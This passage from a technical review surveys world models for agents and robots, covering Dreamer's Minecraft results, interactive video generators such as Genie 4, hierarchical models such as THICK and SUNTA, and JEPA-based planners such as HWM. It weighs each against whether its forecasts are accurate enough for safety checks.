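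The program works backwards through the rollout to calculate a return for each step. It blends the critic's estimate (5 percent) with the return from the next step (95 percent), multiplies the result by the continuation flag and a discount of 0.997, and adds the predicted reward. Training then makes actions more likely if their return exceeded the critic's estimate and less likely if it fell short. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor exploring.

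In Minecraft, where the agent acts 20 times a second, a 15-step rollout lasts 0.75 seconds. If stepping into a tunnel leads to a fall five seconds later, no rollout that starts at the tunnel's entrance includes the fall, and the danger can affect the decision only through the critic. The agent also uses its world model only to train the actor, not to check individual actions during play, so a safety check would have to be an extra component.

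Harm affects training only as lost reward. In Minecraft, the agent receives 1 point for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond and loses 0.01 for each heart of health, so one milestone offsets the loss of 100 hearts. Death reduces the total reward more because it ends the episode. When the model correctly predicts that the episode will not continue, the predicted return includes no reward after that point.

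Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents on this task, and all ten found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. No earlier algorithm had done so without human recordings or a hand-designed curriculum. But by the end of training, an agent obtained a diamond in only 0.4 percent of its episodes. The setting was also easier than the ordinary game because blocks broke faster and agents could craft items with single commands.

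The agents learned by playing the game, including by dying in it. A robot near people can't learn through failures like that. But playing also helped correct the world model. If the actor found an action that worked only because of an error in the model, it would try that action in the real game, and the result would become training data.

### Dreamer 4: compressing frames and predicting the next one

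*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, an agent that learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game itself before its final test. Its world model replaces the RSSM with two larger networks that use the transformer architecture, as large language models do.

The first network, the tokenizer, compresses each frame into 256 vectors of 32 numbers, about 1/84 as many numbers as the frame contains. It learns to reconstruct whole frames from versions in which a random share, up to 90 percent, is hidden. Hafner and colleagues found that this masking made the scenes generated later more spatially consistent. After training, the tokenizer stays fixed.

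The second network, the dynamics model, receives the compressed frames and the mouse and keyboard actions from the last 9.6 seconds and generates the next compressed frame. Anything that has been out of view for longer than that is missing from its input. DreamerV3's recurrent memory has no such cut-off, but it compresses the whole past into one vector.

The dynamics model generates a frame by diffusion, which means that it starts from random numbers and removes the noise in steps. Training mixes a real compressed frame $z_1$ with noise $z_0$,

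$$z_\tau = (1-\tau)\,z_0 + \tau z_1,$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a clean frame). Many such networks learn to predict the velocity $z_1 - z_0$, which points from the noise to the frame. Suppose the correct value of one number in the frame is 3. If the noise is −1, the velocity is 4, and if the noise is 2, the velocity is 1. The clean value is 3 in both cases. A network that predicts velocity therefore has to output fine random detail, and small errors in it can build up as each generated frame becomes input for the next. Dreamer 4 predicts the clean frame instead.

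Hafner and colleagues measured the effect with a score that compares the statistics of generated and real videos, where lower is better. Changing only the network's output barely lowered the score, from 329 to 326. When they also measured the training error on clean frames, the score fell to 151.

The model uses four denoising steps for speed. With 64 steps, the starting version produced 0.8 frames a second on one graphics processor, while the game runs at 20. Cutting the steps to four raised the speed to 9.1 frames a second but worsened the score from 306 to 875. Hafner and colleagues brought the score back to 329 with a "shortcut" method. The network receives the step size as an input and learns to reach the same point in one step as it would in two steps of half the size. In the example above, it would go from −1 to 3 through 0, 1 and 2. Further changes to the training and architecture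 produced a final model with a score of 57 and a speed of 21 frames a second.

Another source of error is that, during a rollout, the model predicts each frame from its own imperfect earlier frames. To prepare the network for this, training gives each frame in a sequence its own level of noise. During generation, the program adds a little noise to the earlier frames, which makes the next frame less sensitive to small defects in them. This can't repair a large error, such as a monster that has vanished.

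### Training inside the frozen model

To build an agent, Hafner and colleagues add a policy and a reward predictor to the trained dynamics model. They first train both on the recordings, with the policy learning to imitate the players' actions. They then train the policy on rollouts, keeping the transformer frozen and updating only the policy and a value function.

Two precautions keep the forecasts from becoming too optimistic. First, the policy receives the world model's internal values as input, but the world model does not receive the task. Otherwise, a model given the task "mine a diamond" might learn to predict a diamond whatever the agent did. Second, the dynamics model does not learn from the half of the training sequences that show a player completing one of the tasks. It learns only from the other half, a representative sample of play that includes failures, unlike the training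 data of the Pong-like game.

Dreamer 4 never plays the real game during training, so nothing corrects the policy if it learns to exploit an error in the world model, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did when the monsters in its learned game stopped shooting. A penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its imitation of human players. This should keep it mostly in situations that the recordings cover, but the penalty does not strictly limit how far the policy can move.

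The method also uses only the sign of each result, which is whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. It therefore penalizes an action with a slightly worse result than expected as much as one that killed the character. This makes training stable across tasks with different rewards, but it would be a poor choice where some failures are far worse than others.

### The offline diamond test

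Each test episode lasted 60 minutes and started in a new world with an empty inventory. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 episodes in which each agent obtained each item. VPT is an earlier OpenAI agent that learned by imitation from 270,000 hours of YouTube video. The Gemma 3 agent is a vision-language model adapted to imitate the same recordings that Dreamer 4 used.

| Item | VPT | Gemma 3 agent | Dreamer 4, imitation only | Dreamer 4, full |
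|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
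| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Practice inside the world model didn't change Dreamer 4's success rate on the easy items but raised it from 16.9 to 29.0 percent for the iron pickaxe. This is the best evidence that the rollouts were accurate enough to learn from, since the versions with and without practice used the same recordings and world model. The diamond figure is based on only seven successful episodes, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.3 and 1.4 percent. It also isn't comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4 percent, because Dreamer 4 had twice as long per episode but had to use the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls.

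The researchers gave the agent a list of 25 tasks that led to a diamond, such as collecting ten logs and then making twenty planks. The policy carried out the tasks in order, but the agent did not work out the route itself.

In a more direct test, a person tried to complete 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft simulator. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis often filled in a large structure that nobody had built. It had apparently learned what usually comes after a few blocks better than it had learned the effect of placing one. Dreamer 4 mostly avoided this, though items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

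These results required less accuracy from the model than a safety check would. Training averages over many rollouts, so a policy can improve if the model's forecasts are right often enough. But a safety check, such as whether the next step leads into lava, needs that particular forecast to be right.

### How much labelled data the model needed

Recordings that include the player's actions are much scarcer than ordinary video, so Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the model on all 2,541 hours of video but gave them action labels for only part of it. They compared 16-frame forecasts with what really happened, and scaled the results so that a model with no action labels scored 0 percent and a model with all of them scored 100. With 10 hours of labels, the model reached 53 percent on a measure of pixel accuracy and 75 percent on one of visual structure. With 100 hours, about 4 percent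 of the total, it reached 85 and 100 percent.

What the model learned about the effects of actions also carried over to new surroundings. One version received action labels only from the Overworld, the game's main setting, and reached 76 and 80 percent in two other settings, a lava-filled underworld and a region of yellow stone and black towers. Its training still included video of both, and a version trained without such video generated the underworld badly. A model may thus not need action labels for a hazard, but it does need footage of it. The test's 16 frames last only 0.8 seconds, so they provide little evidence about slow consequences.

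Hafner and colleagues also trained the model on 180 hours of robot video and let people steer the imagined arm, which picked up objects and flipped a bowl. They judged the physics accurate by eye and did not train a policy for a real robot. Embo, a company whose team includes people who worked on Dreamer, now plans to train one. It announced in November that it will train a single model on internet video and have it practise motor skills in imagined scenarios, but the announcement includes no results (Embo, 2026).

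### Interactive video models

Several companies have trained video models on much broader material, so that a user can explore almost any scene. Many of these are called "world models". In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calls the label one of the "most overloaded terms in AI". The products below differ in how far they predict the consequences of actions. The descriptions come from the companies, except for the duration for Genie 4, which is from the technology site The Verge.

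| System | Input | Output | How long it stays consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 (Google DeepMind, August 2025) | Text description, movement, text commands for events | Video at 720p and 24 frames a second | A few minutes, with a visual memory of up to one minute |
| Atlas (World Labs, September 2026) | Text, images, video, 3D data, camera path | Images, 3D scenes, video at 1440p | Video of up to one minute |
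| Praxis-1 (Runway, September 2026) | Camera views, the robot's state, a task | Robot actions | Does not apply |
| Odyssey-3 (Odyssey, October 2026) | Video, with demonstrations for each type of machine | Video, and control of robots, cars and drones | No figure given |
| Genie 4 (Google DeepMind, October 2026) | Text, images, movement, live text commands | Video with sound | Up to two minutes |

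An interactive model has to generate its frames in order. Many video generators produce all the frames of a clip together, so a user can't act partway through and change what follows. Odyssey therefore excluded them from the world models it compared with an earlier version of its own system. Inaccuracies tend to accumulate when frames are generated in order, as Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain in *Genie 3*. Genie 3 stores no 3D map, so when a user returns to a place, the model has to recover the place's appearance from earlier frames.

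The two minutes reported for Genie 4 are double the limit of Genie 3's public trial, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), a Chinese news article that cites The Verge. Errors can also appear sooner. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collected viewers' comments on Google's own demonstrations, in which a castle tower changed from square to round within about eleven seconds and a motorcyclist gained a helmet although the prompt specified that he had none. These single observations don't show how often such changes happen, but Google acknowledges that objects and details can drift. An ordinary game engine records whether a door is locked, but in Genie 4 the door may be different when the player comes back. A robot that planned with such a model could lose track of an obstacle in the same way.

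Consistency also does not guarantee accuracy. A simulated street can stay the same for two minutes and still differ from the real one. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list real-world locations among the things Genie 3 cannot reproduce exactly, along with interactions between several independent agents, which matter in most traffic accidents.

World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) makes up the parts of a scene that its input photographs don't show. In one demonstration, it received a single photograph of a garden and produced an aerial view in which the garden was right but everything around it was invented. A second photograph corrected the cottage next door, and a third corrected the main house. A planner that used the first view would need to know which parts came from the photograph. Users of Atlas mainly control a camera, which shows more of a scene without changing it. This makes Atlas useful for building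 simulated environments but of little use for predicting what an action would cause.

Praxis-1 has the opposite limitation, in that it outputs an action but no forecast that a person could examine to see why the action was expected to be safe. Runway calls it a "world action model" because it learns how objects behave from large amounts of video, but in the terms used here it is a policy. Runway's earlier GWM-1 generates video frame by frame in response to camera movements, robot commands or audio, according to The Decoder's *Runway unveils first general world model alongside major Gen-4.5 upgrades*. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models that combine both functions in one network. They handle language, images, video, audio and actions, and can either choose a robot's next action or generate video of what a given action would lead to.

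Most of the evidence for Odyssey-3 comes from Odyssey, the company that developed it. *Odyssey-3 world model controls robots, cars and drones from one base* (Popa, 2026) reports that Odyssey drove a car on roads in India after training a driving policy on about 20 hours of data, and that robot arms recovered from mistakes, such as a missed grasp, that were absent from their demonstrations. No failure rate is given for either result. Odyssey also reports the highest score, 66.1, on a test in which models continue videos of physics experiments, but this score counts only the best of eight attempts at each task. A planner could also generate eight forecasts, but it would have no real outcome to compare them with when choosing the best one.

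*Cosmos 3* cites outside rankings, including first place for its robot policy on RoboArena, which compares such policies, and first place among open-source models for its images and videos. These rankings are better evidence than a demonstration, but they measure task success and picture quality, and a model could do well at both and still forecast rare accidents poorly. No developer of these products has published an analysis like the one for Dreamer 4's diamond test, which separates what the predictions contributed from what imitation alone would have achieved.

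### In what sense these models are hierarchical

Dreamer 4's tokenizer and dynamics model form a hierarchy of representations. The tokenizer compresses pixels into a representation, and the dynamics model works only on that representation. This saves a lot of computation and lets the two networks learn separately.

The tokenizer and the dynamics model do not form a hierarchy in time. The tokenizer produces one set of vectors per frame and the dynamics model predicts one set per frame, so the stride between them is 1. A one-minute forecast takes 1,200 predictions, each with four denoising steps, or 4,800 passes through the network. The tokenizer also makes no forecasts that the dynamics model could guide or correct, so the pair lacks the exchange between levels found in predictive coding. DreamerV3 also has no hierarchy in time, since its memory and latent state both update at every step.

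The slower levels used with these models are not part of the learned dynamics. In the diamond test, the slow level was the researchers' list of 25 tasks. In Genie 4, it is Gemini 3.8 Flash, a separate language model that also processes images. Gemini analyses the frames as they appear, plans the next events and checks whether they have happened. If a stove catches fire, it can steer the scene towards smoke, then sprinklers, then people reacting. This keeps the story coherent, but it could mislead someone who uses the scene to predict harm. The sprinklers may come on because Gemini planned it, when in a real kitchen they might have failed.

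## Adding slower levels to models trained on images or rewards

A world model with a single timescale needs 50 predictions to look 50 steps ahead, and each prediction starts from the imperfect result of the last. Suppose each step adds an error of at most $e$ and stretches the error already present by at most a factor $L$. After $H$ steps, the total error is at most

$$e\left(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}\right) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

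With $e = 0.01$, $L = 1.1$ and $H = 50$, this bound is about 11.6, more than a thousand times the error of one step.

A level with a stride of 10 covers the same distance in five steps. Each of them stretches earlier error by $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6. If each also adds an error of 0.03, the bound falls to about 2.2. The gain disappears if a coarse step adds more than about 0.16, which is the bound for ten fine steps in a row. A slower level therefore lowers the bound only if one of its jumps is more accurate than the chain of short steps it replaces. (The bound covers the worst case. Real errors can partly cancel, and if $L$ is below 1 they fade by themselves.)

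Planning with slower levels also takes less compute, because they cover the same time in fewer steps and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, as *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) points out. The designer has to decide when the upper level should take a step.

### A fixed stride

The simplest way to add slower levels is to update each one on a fixed schedule. *Clockwork Variational Autoencoders* (Saxena, Ba and Hafner, 2021) stacks several levels similar to an RSSM, each slower than the one below by the same factor. With three levels and a factor of 6, the top level updates once every 36 frames and holds its state in between. At each update, a level predicts its new state from its own previous state and the current state of the level above. It then corrects the prediction using features of all the frames that the step covers.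 The corrected state conditions the next six states of the level below, and the lowest level decodes its states into images.

Training combines a reconstruction loss with a KL loss at every level, much as in Dreamer, but a level incurs the KL loss only when it updates. Information that stays the same therefore adds less loss when it is stored at the top level, which updates least often. Suppose it takes 3 nats to record the colour of a wall. Reading the colour from every frame at the lowest level would add 108 nats over 36 frames, while storing it at the top level would add 3 nats once. The lowest level could avoid the repeated KL loss by carrying the colour over from frame to frame, but it might fail to preserve it.

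To find out what each level stored, Saxena and colleagues hid the opening frames of maze videos from the top level only. The model still predicted the positions of the camera and nearby walls correctly but gave the walls and floor random textures, so the top level had stored the textures and the lower levels had stored the positions. In videos of drifting digits, the lowest level stored more of the information when the digits moved faster. But *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) found that the upper levels of a JEPA discard fast detail only where the fast and slow parts of a scene change at clearly different rates.

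The clockwork model had the best average rank of five models across four datasets, at 2.25. A version with all levels running at full speed averaged 2.62, and a flat RSSM averaged 2.75. The lead is modest, and the RSSM did better on two of the four measures for videos of people walking, boxing and waving.

In 1,000-frame forecasts of two moving digits, the clockwork model showed the correct digits throughout, while the other models no longer did by about frame 300. But its forecasts of the digits' positions stayed accurate for only about 100 frames, no longer than the RSSM's. A driving model with the same weakness could keep a cyclist in its forecast long after the cyclist's predicted position had become inaccurate.

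### Boundaries where something changes

A fixed stride can cut an event in half. In *Variational Temporal Abstraction* (VTA), by Kim, Ahn and Bengio (2019), the model learns where to place the boundaries between chunks. A network assigns each frame a probability of starting a new chunk. The model copies the upper state from frame to frame within a chunk, then updates it at a boundary and restarts the lower level from it. In videos of bouncing balls, the model placed boundaries where a ball hit a wall or changed colour. The upper level can also move from chunk to chunk without filling in the frames. Saxena and colleagues blamed the restart for sudden jumps in VTA's forecasts, including a walking person who vanished.

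*Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics* (Gumbsch, Sajid and colleagues, 2024) introduces THICK, a hierarchical world model that divides the lower level's memory into two parts. One part updates at every step, while the other, a short vector called the context, changes only when a gate opens. Training penalises each opening. In a simulated robot task, the context changed when the arm grasped a door handle. In a dungeon game, it changed when the agent found a key, picked it up or opened a door.

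THICK's upper level receives the current context and latent state, along with a macro-action that identifies one of the possible next changes. It predicts the latent state and the basic action just before that change, the time until then, and the reward collected on the way. The lower level uses the predicted state and action to compute the new context, and the cycle can repeat. Reaching a door takes one upper-level prediction whether the door is three steps away or thirty. A hazard on the way to the door could appear in the forecast only as lost reward.

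Gumbsch and colleagues used these long jumps to help train a Dreamer agent, with a 10 percent weight in its value estimates. On a set of dungeon tasks with rare rewards, the agent matched or beat DreamerV2, and its gains were larger when a task had several subgoals. In one task, its advantage tended to grow as the corridor got longer, until neither agent could find the reward. In planning tests with a simulated robot arm, the hierarchy made no notable difference on a short task with frequent rewards, but it helped when rewards were rare or the task was long. The strength of the penalty on context changes determines the number of boundaries, and ideally an engineer would tune that strength for every task.

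The most recent of these methods, *SUNTA* (Iiyama, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026), starts a new chunk where surprise peaks at the lower level. It first trains an ordinary RSSM and freezes it. Surprise at each step is the KL divergence between the RSSM's posterior and prior. A second model then takes the RSSM's latent states as its observations. It compresses all the states in a chunk into one upper state, predicts the next upper state, and decodes that into a sequence of lower states.

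A rollout has no observations, so it can't produce this kind of surprise. SUNTA instead decodes the upper state one step at a time, re-encodes the growing sequence, and measures how far the result differs from the upper level's prediction. The chunk ends when this mismatch peaks. Because the encoder has only part of the chunk during this process, it is also trained to infer the same upper state from the start of a chunk as from the whole chunk.

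In one test, a ball changes colour at every bounce, taking the colour it had six bounces earlier. The others used a 3D maze and a row of nine rooms in which each room's texture depends on the room three before it. Each model received the start of a video and then predicted about 250 frames. The table gives the structural similarity between the predicted and real frames, where 1 is a perfect match. LOVE is a version of VTA that also favours compact upper states.

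| Model | Bouncing ball | 3D maze | Nine rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSSM (flat) | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.686 |
| VTA | 0.883 | 0.471 | 0.259 |
| LOVE | 0.887 | 0.517 | 0.206 |
| SUNTA | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.858 |

Iiyama and colleagues conclude that a badly aligned hierarchy is worse than none. The table supports this, although VTA and LOVE beat the flat model on both the ball and the maze when scored by squared pixel error. A version of SUNTA with fixed chunks of ten frames, the only chunk length they tried, scored 0.918 on the ball, hardly better than the flat RSSM. The clockwork model may have gained more from its fixed strides because the digits in its test never changed identity, so no boundary could fall in the wrong place.

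These environments follow simple rules, and after six bounces the ball's future colours are fully determined. SUNTA relies on clear peaks in surprise, so it would work poorly where everything is equally unpredictable. During a rollout, it calculates the mismatch entirely from its own predictions. If it has never encountered a certain kind of collision, nothing in the rollout would mark when one might happen.

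### When the upper level goes unused

Training can leave an upper level unused. If the lower level can store everything needed for reconstruction, storing information in the upper level adds to the KL loss without improving reconstruction. The loss is then lowest when the upper level ignores the observations, which makes its posterior equal to its prior and its KL loss zero.

Saxena and colleagues measured how much information each level stored in a four-level model of the moving digits. From bottom to top, the KL losses were 397, 41, 2.7 and 0.0001 nats, so the fourth level stored practically nothing. It probably had nothing left to store, since the top level of a three-level model had a loss of 6.3 nats, and the identities of two digits take only about 5 nats. But a KL loss near zero can also mean that the lower levels have taken over information that belongs higher up.

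VTA had the second problem. Without limits on the number and length of chunks, it failed to divide the videos properly and became a flat RSSM. For 20-frame clips, Kim and colleagues therefore allowed at most five chunks, each at most ten frames long. THICK makes a second set of predictions without the fast part of the memory, so the context has to carry information needed for those predictions.

Surprise-based boundaries can also disappear as the upper level improves, because its predictions make the lower level's input less surprising. On the bouncing ball, a flat RSSM scored 0.904 in this set of runs, and a two-level model with surprise-based boundaries scored 0.883 when both levels trained together. Training them one after the other raised the score to 0.936, and teaching the encoder to work from fragments raised it to 0.986. But with separate training, the upper level cannot influence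 what the lower level keeps. If the frozen lower level has left out a small, distant hazard, the upper level cannot recover it.

### Managers, workers and puppeteers

Hierarchies for control face a similar problem, because a low-level controller that receives the task reward may learn the task by itself, making the level above it redundant. Director, the agent in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022), therefore gives the task reward only to its upper level. Its world model is a flat RSSM, and the hierarchy consists of two policies that learn from the same rollouts.

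Every eight steps, the upper policy, called the manager, chooses a goal by setting eight variables with eight possible values each, which allows about 17 million goals. A decoder turns these values into a target latent state of 1,024 numbers, which would be harder for the manager to choose directly. The lower policy, called the worker, earns reward only for bringing the latent state close to the target. The manager earns the task reward and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

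Hafner and colleagues tested Director in four mazes, where a simulated four-legged robot had to find an object using its own camera and body sensors. The robot received a reward only while touching the object, and an episode lasted 3,000 steps, or one minute. Director solved all four mazes, while DreamerV2 solved only the smallest. Plan2Explore, a flat agent with an exploration bonus, did not master even the smallest maze, because its erratic movements often flipped the robot over.

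Later results make it less clear how much of this success came from the hierarchy. In the dungeon tasks of Gumbsch and colleagues, Director did best on one but failed to learn the others. They also tested it on a task where it had earlier beaten Dreamer, in which an agent must step on pads in the right order. This time all the agents started with a million steps of exploration data, and Director lost its advantage. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that its earlier lead came from better exploration.

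Director's goals can be decoded into images, so a person can see where the worker is heading, but not the route it will take. If the robot damages something on the way, the manager may lose reward and learn to choose other goals, but the worker isn't rewarded for moving more carefully unless the damage takes it further from its target. Hafner and colleagues also tried giving the worker the task reward, which improved performance further.

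Puppeteer, the system in *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024), has a world model at each of its two levels. Both use TD-MPC2, which learns to predict rewards and future latent states and has no image decoder. The upper model issues abstract commands. The lower model receives a command and the state of the humanoid's body, then plans a short sequence of joint movements that approximately follows the command. The two models train separately, so the lower one can be trained once and reused for every task.

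Compressing actions can also make the upper level's forecasts less certain. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports generally poor results when each macro-action was one of a fixed set of categories, and suggests that the categories lose details that affect the outcome. For example, "push the cup" might slide the cup or tip it over, depending on the force. The lower level could predict which will happen, but the upper level lacks information about the force, so the outcome appears random at that level. An engineer could then mistake the missing information for aleatoric uncertainty.

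### Combining logical and visual predictions

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *H-WM*, use explicit statements at the upper level. A logical state $X$ is the set of statements that are currently true, such as "the drawer is open". An action $a$ has preconditions, a set of statements it makes true and a set it makes false, so the next state is

$$X' = \big(X \setminus \mathrm{Del}(a)\big) \cup \mathrm{Add}(a)$$

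For instance, putting butter in an open drawer deletes "the gripper holds the butter" and adds "the butter is in the drawer". Classical planners use handwritten rules for these changes. H-WM fine-tunes a small language model to predict them, and the same model proposes and scores action sequences.

The visual level receives the current camera image, the positions of the arm's joints, the next logical action and the logical state that action should produce. It uses these to predict the latent features of the image at the end of the subtask. The action and the predicted features guide π0.5, a policy that turns images and instructions into movements. A small network detects when the subtask is complete. Each visual prediction starts from a new camera image, so errors in one do not carry over to the next.

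Huang and colleagues tested the system on five simulated tasks of five to seven steps, such as putting butter and chocolate pudding in a drawer and closing it. The original tasks in the training data had one to three steps. The table gives average results in percent.

| Guidance for π0.5 | Whole task completed | Subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 55.3 |
| Plan in ordinary language | 26.8 | 66.8 |
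| Logical level only | 48.4 | 73.2 |
| Logical level and generated images | 54.4 | 81.1 |
| Logical level and latent features (H-WM) | 64.8 | 84.9 |

The logical level accounts for most of the improvement, since the policy alone often skipped steps or did them in the wrong order. The visual level helped most in a task that involved putting a bowl, salad dressing and pudding in a tray, where it raised success from 4 to 42 percent. On a benchmark with shorter tasks, the gain was smaller and H-WM came second. The guidance also improved success in an eight-step task on a real robot arm. These tests measured how often the robot succeeded, so a wrong forecast counted against H-WM only if it led to a failure.

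Explicit statements would make some safety rules easy to apply. A planner could reject any plan that leaves a stove on, if the model has a statement for whether the stove is on and predicts it correctly. But without a statement for a hand in the drawer, the logical state is the same whether or not a hand is there, so closing the drawer looks equally safe. The visual level might not reveal the danger either, because it predicts only how the scene should look once the drawer is closed.

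## Hierarchies that predict representations instead of images

The visual level of H-WM predicts features of a future image instead of its pixels. A JEPA learns entirely by this kind of prediction, without a decoder or a reward.

### The case for leaving out the pixels

LeCun argued for this design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A camera records many details that nobody can predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind. A model that has to reconstruct the next image is penalized for every leaf it gets wrong, so it uses capacity on leaves that have no bearing on where a car is going. A model that predicts representations can omit the leaves, because its encoder determines which details the representations keep.

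A decoder, however, lets people see what a model expects and, as the Shanghai team argue, what its latent state has lost. Researchers can keep part of this benefit by training a decoder after the model, for viewing only. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) did this in *LeWorldModel* with a small JEPA whose latent state has 192 numbers. The decoded forecasts showed the overall scene correctly but did not fully preserve finer details, such as the angle of a robot's gripper.

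Such pictures can misrepresent the latent state. If an obstacle is missing from one, the latent state may have lost it, or the decoder may have failed to draw it. A decoder can also draw an object that the state does not contain, if that object usually appears in such scenes. Because the decoder plays no part in training the encoder, it does not train the encoder to keep the information a person would want to check.

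### Keeping the latent state from collapsing

Removing the decoder also removes the safeguard that reconstruction gives DreamerV3, so a JEPA needs some other protection against collapse.

One way to prevent collapse is to train the encoder first and then freeze it, though a frozen encoder cannot adapt to the task. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns from ordinary video by hiding patches and predicting their latent features. A version for robots, V-JEPA 2-AC, freezes this encoder and adds a predictor with about 300 million parameters that also receives the robot's actions. DINO-WM does the same with an encoder trained on still images. PLDM instead trains its encoder and predictor together and prevents collapse with a seven-term loss, whose weights are hard to tune.

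*LeJEPA* (2025), by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, replaced such combinations with a single term called SIGReg. LeWorldModel (LeWM) adds it to the prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z), \qquad \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} T(Z u_m)$$

Here $Z$ is a batch of latent states, each $u_m$ is a random direction, and $T$ measures how far the states' projections onto that direction are from a standard bell curve. If the projections match that curve in every direction, a theorem of Cramér and Wold implies that the states follow an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread in all directions. LeWM checks 1,024 directions at each training step.

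For each frequency $t$, the test averages $\cos(th)$ over the projected values $h$ and compares the result with $e^{-t^2/2}$, the average for a standard bell curve. It also compares the average of $\sin(th)$ with zero. At $t = 2$, the target for the cosine average is 0.14. If all the states have collapsed to zero, the average is 1. If half the values are at −1 and half at 1, the average is −0.42. Those two clusters have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so checking only the mean and variance would not distinguish them from a standard bell curve.

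*LeJEPA* proves that a round Gaussian gives the lowest worst-case error on later tasks, which is useful when nobody knows in advance what the latent states will be used for. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) show that SIGReg does not reach a round Gaussian in practice. They also argue that it should not, because a round Gaussian requires a vector's length to be independent of its direction, and another part of LeJEPA's loss ties the two together. Their alternative drops this requirement and matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. This evidence comes from image recognition, but it is a reason to treat SIGReg as a way to discourage collapse, not as a guarantee about the shape of the latent space.

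SIGReg was enough for LeWM to train stably from pixels. The model has 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics processor in a few hours, and has one loss weight to tune, compared with six for PLDM. It planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM and beat both DINO-WM and PLDM on Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. It did worse than both on the simplest task, moving a dot between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg is a poor fit for this task because a position in a plane takes only two numbers, while the loss pushes the model to use 192 independent ones.

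### Two predictors in one latent space

LeWM plans by encoding an image of the goal and searching for actions whose predicted final state is as close as possible to that encoding. It searches with the cross-entropy method, which draws random action sequences, keeps the best, draws new ones near those, and repeats.

This approach has trouble when the robot must first move away from its goal. To carry a cup to a table, the arm must first reach down to the cup, which may make the scene look less like the goal image. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead will tend to move the empty gripper straight to the table.

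The October 2026 version of *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* addresses this with a design called HWM (unrelated to H-WM). HWM has one encoder and two predictors that share its latent space. The lower predictor, $F^{(1)}$, takes one basic action at a time. The upper predictor, $F^{(2)}$, learns from states further apart in a recording and takes a macro-action, which a small network computes from all the basic actions between those states. Each predictor learns only to predict the next latent state in its sequence.

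Planning starts at the top. With $z_1$ as the present state and $z_g$ as the goal, the upper planner searches for the macro-actions

$$l^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{l_{1:H}} \big\lVert z_g - F^{(2)}(l_{1:H}; z_1) \big\rVert_1$$

The first state it predicts along this route, $\tilde z_1$, becomes the subgoal for the lower planner, which searches for the basic actions

$$a^*_{1:h} = \arg\min_{a_{1:h}} \big\lVert \tilde z_1 - F^{(1)}(a_{1:h}; z_1) \big\rVert_1$$

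The robot carries out the first of these and takes a new image, and then both levels plan again. The subgoal needs no translation because both predictors use the same latent space. In the cup example, the subgoal could be the state with the gripper around the cup, so each movement towards the cup counts as progress.

The researchers tested HWM on a real Franka robot arm, with V-JEPA 2-AC as the lower level. They trained the predictors on about 130 hours of robot recordings. The robot received an image of the finished task and no intermediate instructions.

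| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC alone | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup and place it | 0 of 50 (0%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Pick up a box and place it | 0 of 50 (0%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Open or close a drawer | 10 of 35 (about 30%) | 25 of 35 (about 70%) |

The improvement is too large to be chance, but the trials are less informative than their number suggests. HWM made five attempts at each of 27 arrangements of objects and goals, and in 21 arrangements it either succeeded every time or failed every time. It failed all five attempts at the same two arrangements with the cup and with the box. The results are therefore better evidence of which arrangements HWM can handle than of how reliable it would be in a new one.

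In a further test, the researchers gave V-JEPA 2-AC a handmade image of the gripper at the object as an intermediate goal. It then succeeded in 80 percent of trials with both objects, without an upper level. Its predictions had therefore been good enough, and it had failed earlier because its search did not find the right sequence of actions. HWM also reached 80 percent with the handmade images, so its own subgoals were nearly as good as the handmade ones.

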